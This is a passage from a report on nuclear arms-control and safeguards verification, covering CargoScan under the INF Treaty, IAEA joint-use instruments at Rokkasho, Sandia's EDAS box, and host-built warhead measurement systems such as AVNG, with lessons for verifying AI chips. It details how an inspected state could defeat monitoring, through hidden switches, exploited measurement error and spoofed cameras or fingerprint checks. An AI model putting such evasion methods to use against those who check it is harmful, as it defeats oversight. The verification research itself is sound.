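The official history does not specify those steps, recording only that they left CargoScan able to do everything the Memorandum allowed. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) similarly summarises the American government's later account, in which the Soviet side objected to American procedures and the United States modified them. This suggests that the experts mainly changed how the Americans used the machine, though they may also have adjusted the equipment.

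Accounts differ on how serious the episode was. Lifflander remembers that the United States called it an "ambiguity" rather than a violation. But a US government report to Congress in March 1993 listed the ten days of refusal as one of six Soviet violations of the treaty. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, judged that none of the six was militarily significant and attributed them mostly to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure.

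That judgment on CargoScan seems fair. The inspectors had good evidence about the first missile because they had looked at it. They had less about the other two, since a manual inspection involved measuring the canister but not seeing inside it. If the Soviet Union had wanted to cheat, it could perhaps have used that day to get two SS-20s out. But it would have done so while the two governments were arguing about those railcars, and within weeks it agreed to let the Americans scan every later railcar.

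### From START to New START

The two governments reused much of this system in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991 and in force from 1994. Its annexes, also on the Federation of American Scientists website, keep the advance inventory, the examination on arrival, the double seals and the rule against unconnected functions. Under the annexes, if the two sides disagreed about a device, the host impounded it, both sides recorded their views in a joint document, and the device stayed in a store that neither could enter alone. The governments could then take the matter to a standing commission. The inspectors could not use the device in the meantime, so the host's objection stood until the dispute was resolved.

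START also called for the host to supply some equipment. The US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal* lists scales for road vehicles among the inspectors' equipment, with a note that the inspected country provides them. Under the INF Treaty, the two sides had avoided relying on host-supplied scales at the portals by agreeing to open large vehicles instead of weighing them.

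Satellite navigation receivers were harder to authenticate. Inspectors used a receiver belonging to the host to confirm that they were at the right missile silo. At the point of entry, the inspection team tested two receivers, and the team leader sealed them in a container, which the host's escort carried to the silo. The seal protected against tampering on the journey, but the test could show only that the receivers worked at the point of entry, not that they lacked a hidden switch that gave a false position near one particular silo. The risk was probably small, since inspectors taken to the wrong place might notice other discrepancies.

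Under the INF Treaty, either side could add data authentication later if both agreed on the devices. The START list for the United States includes devices for authenticating camera and sensor signals, but the Soviet list does not. Both sides had to send their monitoring data home unencrypted, over two dedicated telephone lines or by satellite, so the host could read all of it, as at Sandia's seismic station.

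The neutron detector lasted longer than any other instrument from the INF Treaty. Sandia National Laboratories' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes how the lab designed it in the late 1980s to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones, and how inspectors under START and New START used the same measurement to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. The detector must have been easier to accept because both sides already knew it.

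Keeping the same instrument for three decades also made spare parts hard to find, and the American team eventually had to telephone retired suppliers to ask whether they had any left. Sandia built a replacement from custom and commercial components, and made fewer than 24 sets. After lengthy discussions, Russia inspected the new equipment for 30 days before approving it, and American inspectors had used it in Russia for the first time by early 2018. The process was long even for a simple neutron counter, and AI chips and their firmware change far more often. A host that examined each new version as carefully would always be behind.

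New START did not provide for permanent posts at factories, and it expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) notes that this left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Negotiations on a replacement had still not begun in late September 2026, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). No treaty now gives either country the right to bring a neutron detector to the other's missile bases.

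### Why the Soviet Union could accept CargoScan

The Soviet Union let a rival point a powerful X-ray machine at its newest missiles, first of all because the machine had a narrow task. The inspectors had one question with two possible answers, so the negotiators could work out in centimetres how much of the missile the inspectors had to see. A broader task, such as identifying the kind of missile in the canister, would have required a much larger image and given the Soviet Union much more reason to refuse.

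The host's staff were also present whenever CargoScan ran. They could check the beam during every scan and see each image, and both sides signed two paper copies of it. The Soviets therefore did not have to examine the machine once, approve it and then trust it for years. This continuous supervision probably gave them more confidence than the examination on arrival, which might easily have missed a hidden function in such a complicated system.

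Reciprocity helped, although it was uneven. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna, and the American commanders regularly flew to Utah to see for themselves. Each country had a reason to treat the other's inspectors reasonably. But the United States never had to admit an X-ray machine, and Magna was less sensitive in one respect, since the Americans were willing to show inspectors the missile stages there. Reciprocity alone does not explain why the Soviet Union took the larger risk.

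Regular channels for complaints mattered too. The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, which began meeting in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on problems at the two factory gates. That work produced the Memorandum. The American who led the March 1990 expert visit to Votkinsk was the defence secretary's representative to the commission, so he presumably knew the history of the argument. But a commission can only help governments that want a settlement. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, point out that the treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not resolve the dispute. They recommend raising such concerns early and in private, before they harden into public positions.

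Finally, the inspectors could fall back on simpler methods. If the infrared sensors failed, they measured vehicles with a tape, and if the Soviet side refused a scan, they could ask to look inside the canister. This made the dispute much less dangerous, because the United States did not have to choose between trusting the Soviet declaration and abandoning the treaty. Looking inside was an option only because the Soviet Union was willing to let foreigners see an SS-25, and inspectors have no such fallback with a nuclear warhead.

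## IAEA instruments shared with plant operators

The American inspectors at Votkinsk lived next to their machines and could watch them day and night. The IAEA, which checks civil nuclear plants around the world, can rarely do this. In the larger plants, material moves automatically behind heavy shielding, where nobody can follow it in person. The instruments are in buildings the operator controls and have to keep measuring while the inspectors are away. Some of them belong to the operator or to its government.

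In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines *joint use equipment* as equipment it has authorised for possible shared use with a state, a regional authority or a plant operator. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is one such authority. The authorisation covers a particular case of sharing, which the parties describe in documents called a joint use arrangement, so approval at one plant doesn't automatically carry over to another.

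### Reasons for and against sharing

Automated plants need elaborate and often expensive instruments inside the process areas. In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, Tolk and Zendel (2009) call sharing these instruments "the only viable solution" if the IAEA is to work effectively and efficiently. Sharing divides the cost of buying and maintaining them, eases the burden of inspections on the operator, and reduces radiation exposure for inspectors and technicians. Sometimes the operator's equipment also provides data that a separate instrument could not collect. The standard agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also favors sharing, because it requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's own system of accounting for nuclear material and avoid unnecessary duplication.

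Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories, and Zendel, of the IAEA, also give reasons against sharing. Outsiders may doubt that the IAEA reached its conclusions independently, and the agency may struggle to confirm that the data are genuine. An operator who knows exactly how an instrument performs, or who can read its output, can more easily evade it. The extra protection that a shared instrument needs may also cost more than a separate instrument. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) repeats most of these reasons ten years later and adds that some of the operator's data may be commercially sensitive.

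The IAEA's formal policy on joint use, which came into force in April 2006, permits sharing instruments under strict conditions. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, called the agency's interpretation very restrictive because it kept inspectors from using many instruments that plants already had. The laboratory urged negotiations on a more flexible interpretation.

### The conditions

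The IAEA wants to be involved while engineers are still designing the plant and its instruments, because adding authentication features to a finished design is expensive and sometimes impossible. *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator* (Tolk, Merkle and Aparo, 2008) describes a system designed with long cables between the sensors and the electronics that digitised the signals. The builders left the cables unprotected. When the flaw was discovered, the plant had to add several hundred metres of tamper-indicating conduit with sealed junction boxes, and inspectors then had to keep checking the conduit and the seals.

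The next step is a vulnerability analysis, in which specialists look for ways to defeat the equipment. Every IAEA instrument must pass one before the agency authorises it. Shared equipment needs a second analysis of the system as the parties will use it, because a design that is secure when only inspectors use it may have weaknesses once the operator is also connected to it. The Deputy Director General who heads the IAEA's safeguards department must then approve the arrangement. If the equipment falls short of a requirement, the parties must agree on extra measures to compensate.

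Once the IAEA has authenticated the equipment, it applies its own seals or common seals. The operator can then open the equipment only when an inspector is present, even if the operator owns it and it has broken down. IAEA staff must do all maintenance on security-critical parts. An operator who needs the instrument to run the plant may therefore have to wait for someone to arrive.

The IAEA has similar control over software. It must approve every upgrade and patch and normally installs them itself, whereas the vendor of an AI chip normally controls its firmware updates. A large change to the IAEA's software may call for a new vulnerability review. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, Haddal, DeLand and colleagues recommend further reviews after any modification to the equipment. They also recommend that users compute a digital fingerprint of new software and compare it with one the supplier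 has sent by another route, such as post or telephone. This would reveal a change made in transit, but not one the supplier made before computing the fingerprint.

The equipment must sign its data before the operator can alter them. The sensor and any cable that carries its raw, unsigned signal must be inside a tamper-indicating enclosure or conduit, so it is best to sign the data as close to the sensor as possible. Signed data can travel safely over ordinary cables. Tolk and colleagues mention at least one installation that sends signed data over the host country's network and stores them on its computers.

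Finally, the operator must declare how much material it has before it sees the IAEA's measurements. Sandia's seismic station let the host read everything at once, but the IAEA encrypts data that it doesn't intend to share and may never release some of it. An operator therefore has to let messages it cannot read leave its building. This is easier to accept in a civil plant, where the secrets are mostly commercial, than in a weapons plant. Tolk and colleagues suggest that joint use may not be appropriate if the delay in seeing the measurements causes an operator serious problems.

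### How an early look at the data could help a cheat

Every measurement has some error, and an operator who knows the error in the inspectors' reading can use it to hide the removal of material. Suppose a tank holds exactly 20 kilograms of plutonium in solution, which the operator knows from its own careful measurements. The inspectors' instrument is accurate to 0.05 per cent and reads low, at 19.99 kilograms. If the operator sees this reading before declaring its stock, it can declare 19.99 kilograms, which matches the instrument, and later remove the other 10 grams.

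An operator who must declare first does not know whether the instrument will read high or low. If it reads high, at 20.01 kilograms, a declaration of 19.99 is 20 grams below the reading, twice what the instrument's error can explain.

Ten grams is far too little for a weapon. Repeating the trick is risky if the errors are random, because about half the readings will be high, so inspectors who add up a year's results will notice that the operator's total is too low. A steady error is more dangerous because it does not cancel out.

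The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in northern Japan, shows how much plutonium a small measurement error could hide. Its designers planned for 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) gives a ratio of plutonium to spent fuel for a small German plant, and at that ratio Rokkasho's fuel would contain about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium. An instrument that read 0.05 per cent low all year would miss 4 kilograms, half of what the IAEA treats as enough for a nuclear weapon. An operator who saw the readings could discover the error and exploit it by declaring whatever the instrument showed. The 0.05 per cent figure is optimistic, because it is only the uncertainty in volume for Rokkasho's most important tanks, and measuring the concentration of plutonium adds more.

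Other signals can also help an operator cheat. If a motion sensor switches on a camera, an operator who can see the switching signal can experiment to find out what the sensor misses. Tolk and Zendel suggest disguising such signals. They also warn that shared data can reveal when a seal or instrument has failed, and an operator could then move something with less risk of detection.

### Planning for a dishonest state

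The IAEA plans for an operator who cheats with its government's help, even at plants where nobody suspects anything. Tolk and Zendel call this assumed adversary the "National Level Threat". It knows everything about the system except the passwords and the secret or private keys, and it can probably obtain a copy to practise on. It has expert codebreakers and may know of unpublished software flaws. It can reach every cable outside the sealed enclosures and pick up stray radio emissions to work out when an instrument is taking a measurement. It can also deceive the detector without touching the electronics, by adding shielding or a radioactive source.

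Partners in these arrangements often ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that the trust these partners want would let them alter the equipment or the data, and that only the IAEA's Director General could order inspectors to grant it. People also ask whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with IAEA equipment. Tolk and Zendel think that if the equipment is inadequately protected, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

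The assumed adversary can also counterfeit an enclosure exactly, so it could break one open and replace it. Inspectors therefore need seals that are harder to copy. The IAEA uses two types. A passive seal has no monitoring electronics, and inspectors recognise it by a unique number and by patterns or markings on its body. An active seal contains a battery-powered circuit that continuously monitors a loop, for example of optical fibre, and records each opening. Cryptography protects its identity and records. With either type, inspectors also have to examine the container and how the seal is attached, because someone could cut through the back of the box without breaking the seal.

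Critics writing in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy complained that the IAEA had adopted seals from American domestic use, including its metal cup seal. American laboratory staff said they had modified the seals first, but the critics examined them and found only very minor changes. If the critics were right, this was a weakness, since a domestic seal mainly has to stop thieves and dishonest employees, while an IAEA seal may have to resist a government.

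According to Haddal and colleagues, an independent third party reviews an instrument for weaknesses, in addition to its developers. The review is done through a Member State Support Programme, under which a country provides the IAEA with technical help. It goes through a different country's programme from the one developing the instrument, so a laboratory doesn't assess its own work. But the two countries could still be close allies, and a third country that distrusted both might not find the result very reassuring.

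### Rokkasho

Ehinger and Johnson describe Rokkasho as the largest and most complex inspection task the IAEA had faced. Rokkasho is a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates the plutonium and uranium from the waste. The IAEA began preparing to inspect it in 1987, and from 1988 to 1992 more than 50 experts met to discuss how to inspect such a large plant. They preferred independent instruments but thought that limited money and space would sometimes make it necessary to use the operator's.

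The plant ended up with more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. The IAEA shares most of the systems with the Japanese government and some also with the operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited.

Many of the instruments measure the liquid in the plant's tanks. Air bubbles out of a tube that dips into the tank, and the deeper and denser the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape. With a careful calibration, inspectors can work out the volume from the pressure. They divided the tanks into two groups:

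- At the 12 most important tanks, the IAEA and the Japanese government have their own high-accuracy pressure gauges, which they connected to the tanks' existing tubes. The system authenticates the readings before sending them to the inspectors' computer. On the two most critical tanks, further sensors check the air flow, since even a perfect gauge would give a false reading if someone interfered with the tube.
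- At 80 less important tanks, mostly with ordinary industrial gauges, the signal from the operator's gauge splits in two. One copy goes to the operator and the other to a cabinet belonging to the inspectors.

Splitting the signal means inspectors don't need a second gauge, but they then depend on the operator's gauge. They reduce this risk with software that compares how much liquid left one tank with how much arrived in the next, and raises an alarm if the pattern of a transfer looks unusual. To hide a theft, the operator would have to falsify several readings consistently, possibly including some from a gauge it does not control.

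The inspectors also share the operator's system for taking samples. Air pushes small containers through a network of pipes at about 20 metres a second. Each container goes to a sampling bench, where a needle fills the vial inside it from a tank, and then to a laboratory that the IAEA shares with the Japanese government. The inspectors installed their own detectors along the pipes to track the containers and record their travel times, because a container that took a detour or stopped on the way should arrive late.

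Ehinger and Johnson acknowledge that such measurements could never be sensitive enough to statistically detect the loss of one weapon's worth of plutonium from such a large plant. The IAEA therefore also planned short-notice visits and random samples, and wanted quick access to operating records, to check that the plant was running as the operator had declared.

Sharing proved difficult and expensive. Most of the systems had few or no authentication features when the plant installed them, and adding these later raised the total cost significantly. The inspectors had planned to share the operator's instrument for measuring plutonium in waste drums, but could not justify the cost of authenticating it. Instead, they remeasure randomly chosen drums with a separate gamma-ray detector. Ehinger and Johnson conclude that the operator, the state and the IAEA should each have independent instruments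 wherever possible, and that IAEA ownership might have been cheaper in the end. They still expect the lack of space in plants to make some sharing necessary.

These lessons come from building and testing the plant, not from years of normal production. Thomas Thor's *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, an interview from after 2022, describes a plant whose operator was still testing and upgrading equipment and hoped to start operating in 2025 or 2026.

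The IAEA remained open to joint use after this experience. Its 2019 guide for designers, *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants*, suggests sharing equipment where this makes a plant simpler and more efficient, but advises building in authentication before anyone buys the equipment. It also recommends minimizing physical connections between the inspectors' and the operator's data systems.

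The agency chose extensive sharing again for J-MOX, a plant under construction next to Rokkasho that will turn the plutonium into reactor fuel. *J-MOX Project*, by Chew, Emmer and colleagues, describes the plans as of about 2024, which include more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. This time, a joint committee of the IAEA, the Japanese authorities and the operator has met since 2006 to approve each stage of the shared equipment, from requirements to test results and maintenance plans.

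Despite early involvement, the IAEA still had to work out how to securely split the signals from one J-MOX system and authenticate its data. The system measures plutonium left inside the sealed work cabinets, and the operator is buying it from the American laboratory at Los Alamos. Building work stopped after the 2011 Fukushima accident and only fully resumed in 2022. Chew and colleagues warn that further delays could leave equipment ageing in storage and software out of date before the plant opens.

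### Copying data from the operator's own sensor

Inspectors can make some use of instruments that meet none of these conditions. Tolk and Zendel would let the IAEA use untrusted operator data as additional information, to check for consistency with its other information. They also allow for an intermediate case, in which equipment falls short of the full requirements but other measures establish that its data are authentic.

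The small German plant, at Karlsruhe, shows how useful a consistency check can be. Inspectors there copied readings from the paper chart recorders of 25 tanks. Nobody had authenticated the recorders, but the inspectors used the data several times to resolve discrepancies. Ehinger and Johnson point out that coordinating false traces on several recorders by hand would have taken the operator great effort. This protection is weaker at modern plants, because a computer could generate consistent false readings for every tank.

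Sandia's Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) is meant to make an operator's data more useful to inspectors. It is a small box that sits in the cable between the operator's instrument and the operator's computer. The original signal runs straight through, while the box copies it, adds the time, signs and encrypts the copy, and sends it to the inspectors' computer. Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues list each side's requirements in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. The inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy that nobody could alter or intercept. The operator wanted a box that could never send anything back down the line, would not interrupt the signal if it failed, and was easy to bypass.

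These requirements conflict slightly. The box's clock and the instrument's clock can drift apart, so the box might occasionally misread a bit, and it cannot request a repeat because it is not allowed to transmit. An error in the last digit of a weight hardly matters, but a P misread as a Q in a barcode would identify the wrong cylinder. Thomas and colleagues tried for several months to provoke such an error in the laboratory and never saw one.

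Sandia and Euratom then tried the system at Springfields, a nuclear fuel factory in England. They connected one box to a barcode scanner and another to a scale at a gate used by uranium hexafluoride cylinders entering and leaving the plant. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that over nine months the boxes copied 698 barcode readings and 663 weights, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

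*EDAS Technology and Commercialization* (Hymel and Thomas, 2016) describes several faults that the trial also exposed. The box's clock reset whenever the power failed, which undermined any claim about when a reading was taken. The box could not detect when someone disconnected the operator's cable, and it needed a tamper-indicating enclosure to protect its keys. Sandia redesigned it with a battery for the clock, a sensor for disconnected cables and a circuit that destroys the keys within about 50 millionths of a second if it detects tampering. The parts for one unit cost roughly $370 in a batch of ten. At the end of 2016, Sandia was still testing the new version and discussing it with possible manufacturers.

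The perfect match at Springfields shows that the boxes copied accurately. It is not evidence that the scale's readings were true, because the comparison was with the operator's own records, and none of the trial's stated goals involved trying to deceive the system. By agreement with the operator, the box was connected after the scale's control unit, which passed on a weight only when the plant's system requested one. If the operator altered the control unit or did not request a reading, the inspectors would get an accurate copy of a false or incomplete record.

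Sharing the instruments also carries a risk for the operator. Inspectors learn little from a single weight, but Thomas and colleagues expected that inspectors who followed the barcodes and weights for long enough could work out how much uranium the factory processed and which cylinders were inside. Some of that information could be commercially sensitive, even though the operator had agreed to share each reading.

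A weight is fairly easy to check independently, and the IAEA has its own equipment for weighing these cylinders. Finch and colleagues also propose sharing operator data at plants that will seal spent fuel in canisters for permanent burial. Data from the operator's cranes and transporters would be used to track the fuel's weight and movement. The IAEA would have less opportunity to correct a mistake at these plants, because nobody can measure the fuel again after it is sealed in for burial. The IAEA's glossary describes a system that could help by comparing the operator's declarations with the inspectors' data as they arrive, and telling the operator when they match and it may weld the canister shut.

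## Warhead measurement systems built by the inspected state

At Rokkasho, the IAEA could seal the operator's equipment, approve its software and make the operator declare its stock before seeing the readings. A state that lets inspectors check plutonium from its nuclear weapons is unlikely to accept such terms, because the readings may be secret. From the late 1990s, American and Russian specialists therefore planned instruments that the inspected state would build, install and operate while inspectors watched. These projects are the closest nuclear verification has come to relying on a rival's hardware, although none of the main ones was used to verify a treaty.

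### Why the host builds the instrument

The inspected state builds the measurement system mainly to protect its secrets. *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues, 2001) explains that Russia was to build the systems for its plutonium store at Mayak so that they would not reveal classified information to the United States.

*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) adds that any equipment at a nuclear weapons site must meet the site's own rules on safety, health, security and the environment, whatever the agreement says. Luke, who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, therefore assumes that the host will provide the equipment even when both sides have developed it together. He also thinks the monitor will naturally distrust the result, so the host has to show that it cannot influence the measurement.

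### From radiation to a coloured light

The usual instrument is an *attribute measurement system*. An attribute is a simple property that both sides agree to check, often whether some quantity is above or below a threshold. A Russian system called AVNG, for example, checked whether a container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, and whether there were more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. It worked as follows:

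1. A germanium detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays. Plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so these showed whether any was present.
2. The computer compared the intensities of gamma rays from the two isotopes near 640,000 electronvolts to calculate their ratio. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little plutonium-240.
3. A second detector counted neutrons that arrived almost together. Plutonium-240 atoms often split without any outside cause and release several neutrons at once, so these bunches indicated how much of that isotope was present.
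4. The computer combined the neutron result with the isotope ratio to work out the total mass of plutonium.
5. It compared each value with its threshold, and only the yes-or-no results went through the information barrier to the red and green lights.

The sources used to test AVNG show why the mass calculation needs both detectors. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) lists one source with 1 kilogram of plutonium, of which 17.2 per cent, or 172 grams, was plutonium-240. Another contained weapons-grade plutonium with 6.6 per cent plutonium-240. Two kilograms of that material would contain 132 grams of the isotope, so with the neutron count alone, the 1-kilogram source could be mistaken for more than 2 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium.

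The two sides can choose thresholds that reveal no secrets. In a demonstration in 2000, the United States set the mass threshold at 500 grams because it had already declassified the fact that every plutonium core in its weapons contains at least that much. But an easy threshold makes the result less informative. A green light shows that the item belongs to a broad class, and a host could pass the test with weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a warhead.

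### The demonstration of August 2000

On 16 August 2000, American laboratories demonstrated a measurement system at Los Alamos that they had designed and built themselves. The United States acted as the inspected state, and a Russian delegation took the role of the monitor and watched. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* describes how the Americans measured a real weapon component, a plutonium core known as a *pit*, and confirmed its declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

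The system checked six attributes of the plutonium: its presence, its isotope ratio, its mass, whether it was free of oxide, whether it dated from before 1997, and whether it was roughly symmetrical. For symmetry, the neutron count in each of eight detector banks had to be within 15 per cent of the average.

The Americans first measured two unclassified plutonium samples in an open mode, which displayed the full data. They then measured the pit in a secure mode, which showed only the lights. Afterwards they let the Russians choose one of the unclassified samples and measured it again, this time in secure mode, to show that the two modes gave the same answers. They also showed that the system shut down if anyone tried to breach the barrier. At the end, the Russians could look at the equipment and question the experts.

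The open mode was meant to help the monitor. MacArthur (2000) notes in *Information Barriers* that a security shell is difficult to authenticate if it is always closed, so inspectors need some way to see inside when nothing secret is present.

The demonstration was good evidence that a host can protect its secrets while measuring a pit. The organisers also wanted to convince the Russians that an inspecting party could fully authenticate such a system, but the evidence for this was much weaker. Geelhood and colleagues, who studied the equipment afterwards, found parts that nobody could have authenticated. One circuit board contained a programmable chip that loaded its configuration from a memory chip each time it was switched on. The designers had provided no way to examine that configuration or to confirm that the right one was running. A separate hardware barrier was meant to protect the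 output from software changes, but software could easily have defeated it. Geelhood and colleagues warned that these earlier systems did not set a precedent for accepting equipment that a monitor cannot authenticate.

### The plan for Mayak

The United States was then paying for most of the new store at Mayak. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, says the expected American contribution had risen from $275 million to $413 million, while Russia had provided less than 14 per cent of the funding. The money would now pay for only one of the two planned buildings, with room for 25,000 containers. Negotiators had drafted but not concluded an agreement that could assure the United States that the plutonium was secure and would not return to weapons. Russia had also not accepted American proposals for confirming that the plutonium came from dismantled weapons.

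The plan that Geelhood and colleagues describe had several layers:

- A Russian-built recording device would check every container on arrival for plutonium with a weapons-grade isotope ratio.
- A Russian-built attribute measurement system would test a random sample of the stored containers. It would also check the mass and whether the plutonium was metal.
- Cameras, seals and radiation sensors would watch the store between American visits. The cameras were likely to be a model that the IAEA already accepted, and Geelhood and colleagues assumed that the United States could supply some of the seals.

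American laboratories were to specify and examine the equipment. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Technical Statement of Work for the Four-Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (June 2001) set out work on a system intended for the Russian store. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory led the team that would authenticate the equipment.

That team listed ways a cheating host could deceive the cameras and sensors, such as cutting the power long enough to drain the batteries, severing a wire "accidentally", or putting a poster of a normal scene in front of the lens. A hidden switch might also make a camera replay an uneventful recording. The team thought that only seals on the covers of the storage shafts could reliably show that no container had moved, but the floor had to stay perfectly flat, and the covers had no suitable place for a seal. Seals supplied by Russia would have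 done little to stop the Russian state from cheating, because it could easily obtain identical replacements.

The store began accepting plutonium in July 2006. *Mayak Production Association*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, reports that the two governments had by then resolved their disagreements over transparency, access and liability. Observers at the time were less sure, and wondered whether the United States had simply decided that secure storage mattered more. The Russian-built measurement systems appear never to have entered service. NTI's *Russia's Policies and Approach to Plutonium Management, Use and Disposition* (2024) reports that the store holds 25 tons of plutonium in pits, which Russia has promised not to use for weapons.

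### What a test cannot find

The planners worried most about a hidden switch. A radio signal could trigger it, but Geelhood and colleagues also list much less obvious triggers. The host's operator might hold a button down for a particular length of time or leave a particular gap between two presses. The switch could also respond to a container's bar code or weight, or to a signal through a computer port that was supposed to be unused.

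Functional testing checks whether the instrument gives correct results when it measures known sources. Kouzes and Fuller say it can find bad design, faulty construction or a breakdown, but not a feature that the host triggers selectively. The host does not trigger the feature during a test, so a rigged instrument behaves like one that has not been tampered with.

The monitor could search for the trigger by trial and error, but there can be too many possibilities to test. Suppose the switch responds to the three gaps between four button presses, and each gap can have any of 100 lengths, a tenth of a second apart. Testing all one million combinations would take 19 years at ten minutes per measurement, and the monitor would first have to guess that the trigger was the timing of the button presses.

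Designers can remove some triggers instead. Geelhood and colleagues suggest putting a simple circuit between each button and the computer, so that the computer registers that someone pressed the button but not for how long. They also suggest grounding unused input lines, shielding the whole system against radio signals, and preventing the system from sensing whether it is in open or secure mode. If a rigged instrument could sense the mode, it could give correct results when the monitor was able to check them and false ones when the monitor could see only the lights.

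### Four tests and the tools for them

The US Authentication Task Force therefore made functional testing only part of authentication. Each of its four requirements calls for a different kind of evidence:

- **The design is correct.** The monitor reads complete documentation for the hardware and software, ideally while it can still ask for changes.
- **The builder followed the design.** The monitor may watch the construction, and it photographs the circuit boards and compares them with the drawings.
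- **The system works as designed.** The monitor tests it with radiation sources that it has already measured on its own equipment.
- **No hidden feature passes material that should fail.** The monitor takes a duplicate system home, traces its signals, reads all its software and looks for anything that the agreed task does not need.

Seals and cameras then help show that the examined equipment has not changed. Pacific Northwest's specialists thought random selection was perhaps the most powerful tool. The monitor chooses which of several identical modules to install and which to take away, so a host that rigs a module risks having the monitor examine it.

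Kouzes and colleagues would also have the monitor work out in advance how the host might cheat, how likely each method is and what the host would lose if caught. The monitor would keep this analysis and some of its checks secret, because a host that does not know every check is easier to deter.

### Matching the source code to the program

Ordinary documents are of limited help in finding a hidden switch, because whoever added it will not have described it in the manual. Source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is more useful because, if it is complete, it includes the instructions for every feature, even secret ones.

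The monitor can rely on the source code only if the instrument's program was built from it. A host could hand over clean code and install something else. Geelhood and colleagues therefore require the host to supply the source code, the compiler and full instructions for producing the working program. The monitor then builds the program itself, and the result must match the host's program bit for bit. The monitor must also show that the same program is in the instrument.

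The monitor can do this last step in two ways. It can choose a memory chip at random, take it home and compare its contents with the reference copy. Or it can enter a random number at the site and have the machine combine that number with the contents of its memory to produce a short fingerprint, which the monitor checks against its own calculation. Nobody can prepare the right fingerprint without knowing the number.

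A machine with spare memory could defeat the fingerprint check by keeping a clean copy of its program to use when the fingerprint is calculated and running a different program during measurements. Geelhood and colleagues recommend that designers remove or disable all unused memory, partly because it might hold unexamined software.

### Older processors and fewer functions

Every extra function gives the monitor more to examine and the host another place to hide something. Pacific Northwest's specialists therefore advise designers to choose simple components even at some cost in performance, for example an older processor in place of a faster one with many features that the task doesn't need. (Later designers went much further in this direction.)

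Geelhood and colleagues apply the idea to almost every part of the system. They reject Microsoft Windows because it is too complex, has undocumented features and comes without source code, and would prefer a measurement program that runs without an operating system. The program should be stored in a memory chip that can be written only once. The circuit boards should have only two layers and no buried wiring, so that an inspector can follow each connection by eye. The documentation should include the purchase history of every component, down to the production run.

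Authentication is expensive if it is left until late in a project. Using software without source code may save a little money at first, but someone then has to reconstruct how it works, which costs far more. At Mayak, the design and authentication teams shared a budget, so a cheap design could easily have made the whole project more expensive.

### Buying the same part anonymously

Even a simple instrument contains commercial parts that neither government can examine completely. A processor, for example, may have code built into its circuitry that the manufacturer does not publish. Geelhood and colleagues would accept such a chip without seeing the code if the manufacturer had documented the chip well and sold it in large numbers, and if the host could not alter the code without destroying the chip.

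Because the market is large, the monitor can buy the same model anonymously and compare it with the host's to catch a specially altered batch. This check is much harder with custom-made chips. Geelhood and colleagues point out that the host might have ordered two kinds that look identical but work differently, and could then swap them. They therefore discourage using custom chips unless an inspector can read out their programming.

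The comparison still cannot reveal a feature that the manufacturer built into every unit, but this risk was fairly small at Mayak. A company selling ordinary processors worldwide had no obvious reason to help Russia pass off fake plutonium, and could hardly have known that one of its chips would end up in a Russian plutonium store. These reasons for trust are much weaker when the manufacturer knows what the chip will be used for and is subject to the host's laws.

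### AVNG, built in Russia with American money

AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA launched in 1996. The IAEA would have inspected plutonium that the two countries had released from their weapons programmes. All three contributed to AVNG's initial design. Rockwood and Shea write in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the initiative ended in 2002 and left a model agreement that governments could still use.

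Work on the AVNG instrument continued after the initiative ended. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues, 2010) dates the contract to 30 November 2001. The United States paid for the system, and VNIIEF, the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, built and demonstrated it, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). The laboratory used commercially available components for the measuring and control equipment and put it all in a shielded room.

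AVNG followed much of the American design advice. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG Authentication Features*, describe two computers with a strictly one-way connection. A control computer sensed whether the container was classified and controlled whether the system showed the full data, which was called open mode. The measuring computer could receive nothing from the control computer, so it had no information about which mode the system was in and was supposed to treat every item the same way. The system allowed open mode only if the container had special grooves in its sides, which an observer could see at once.

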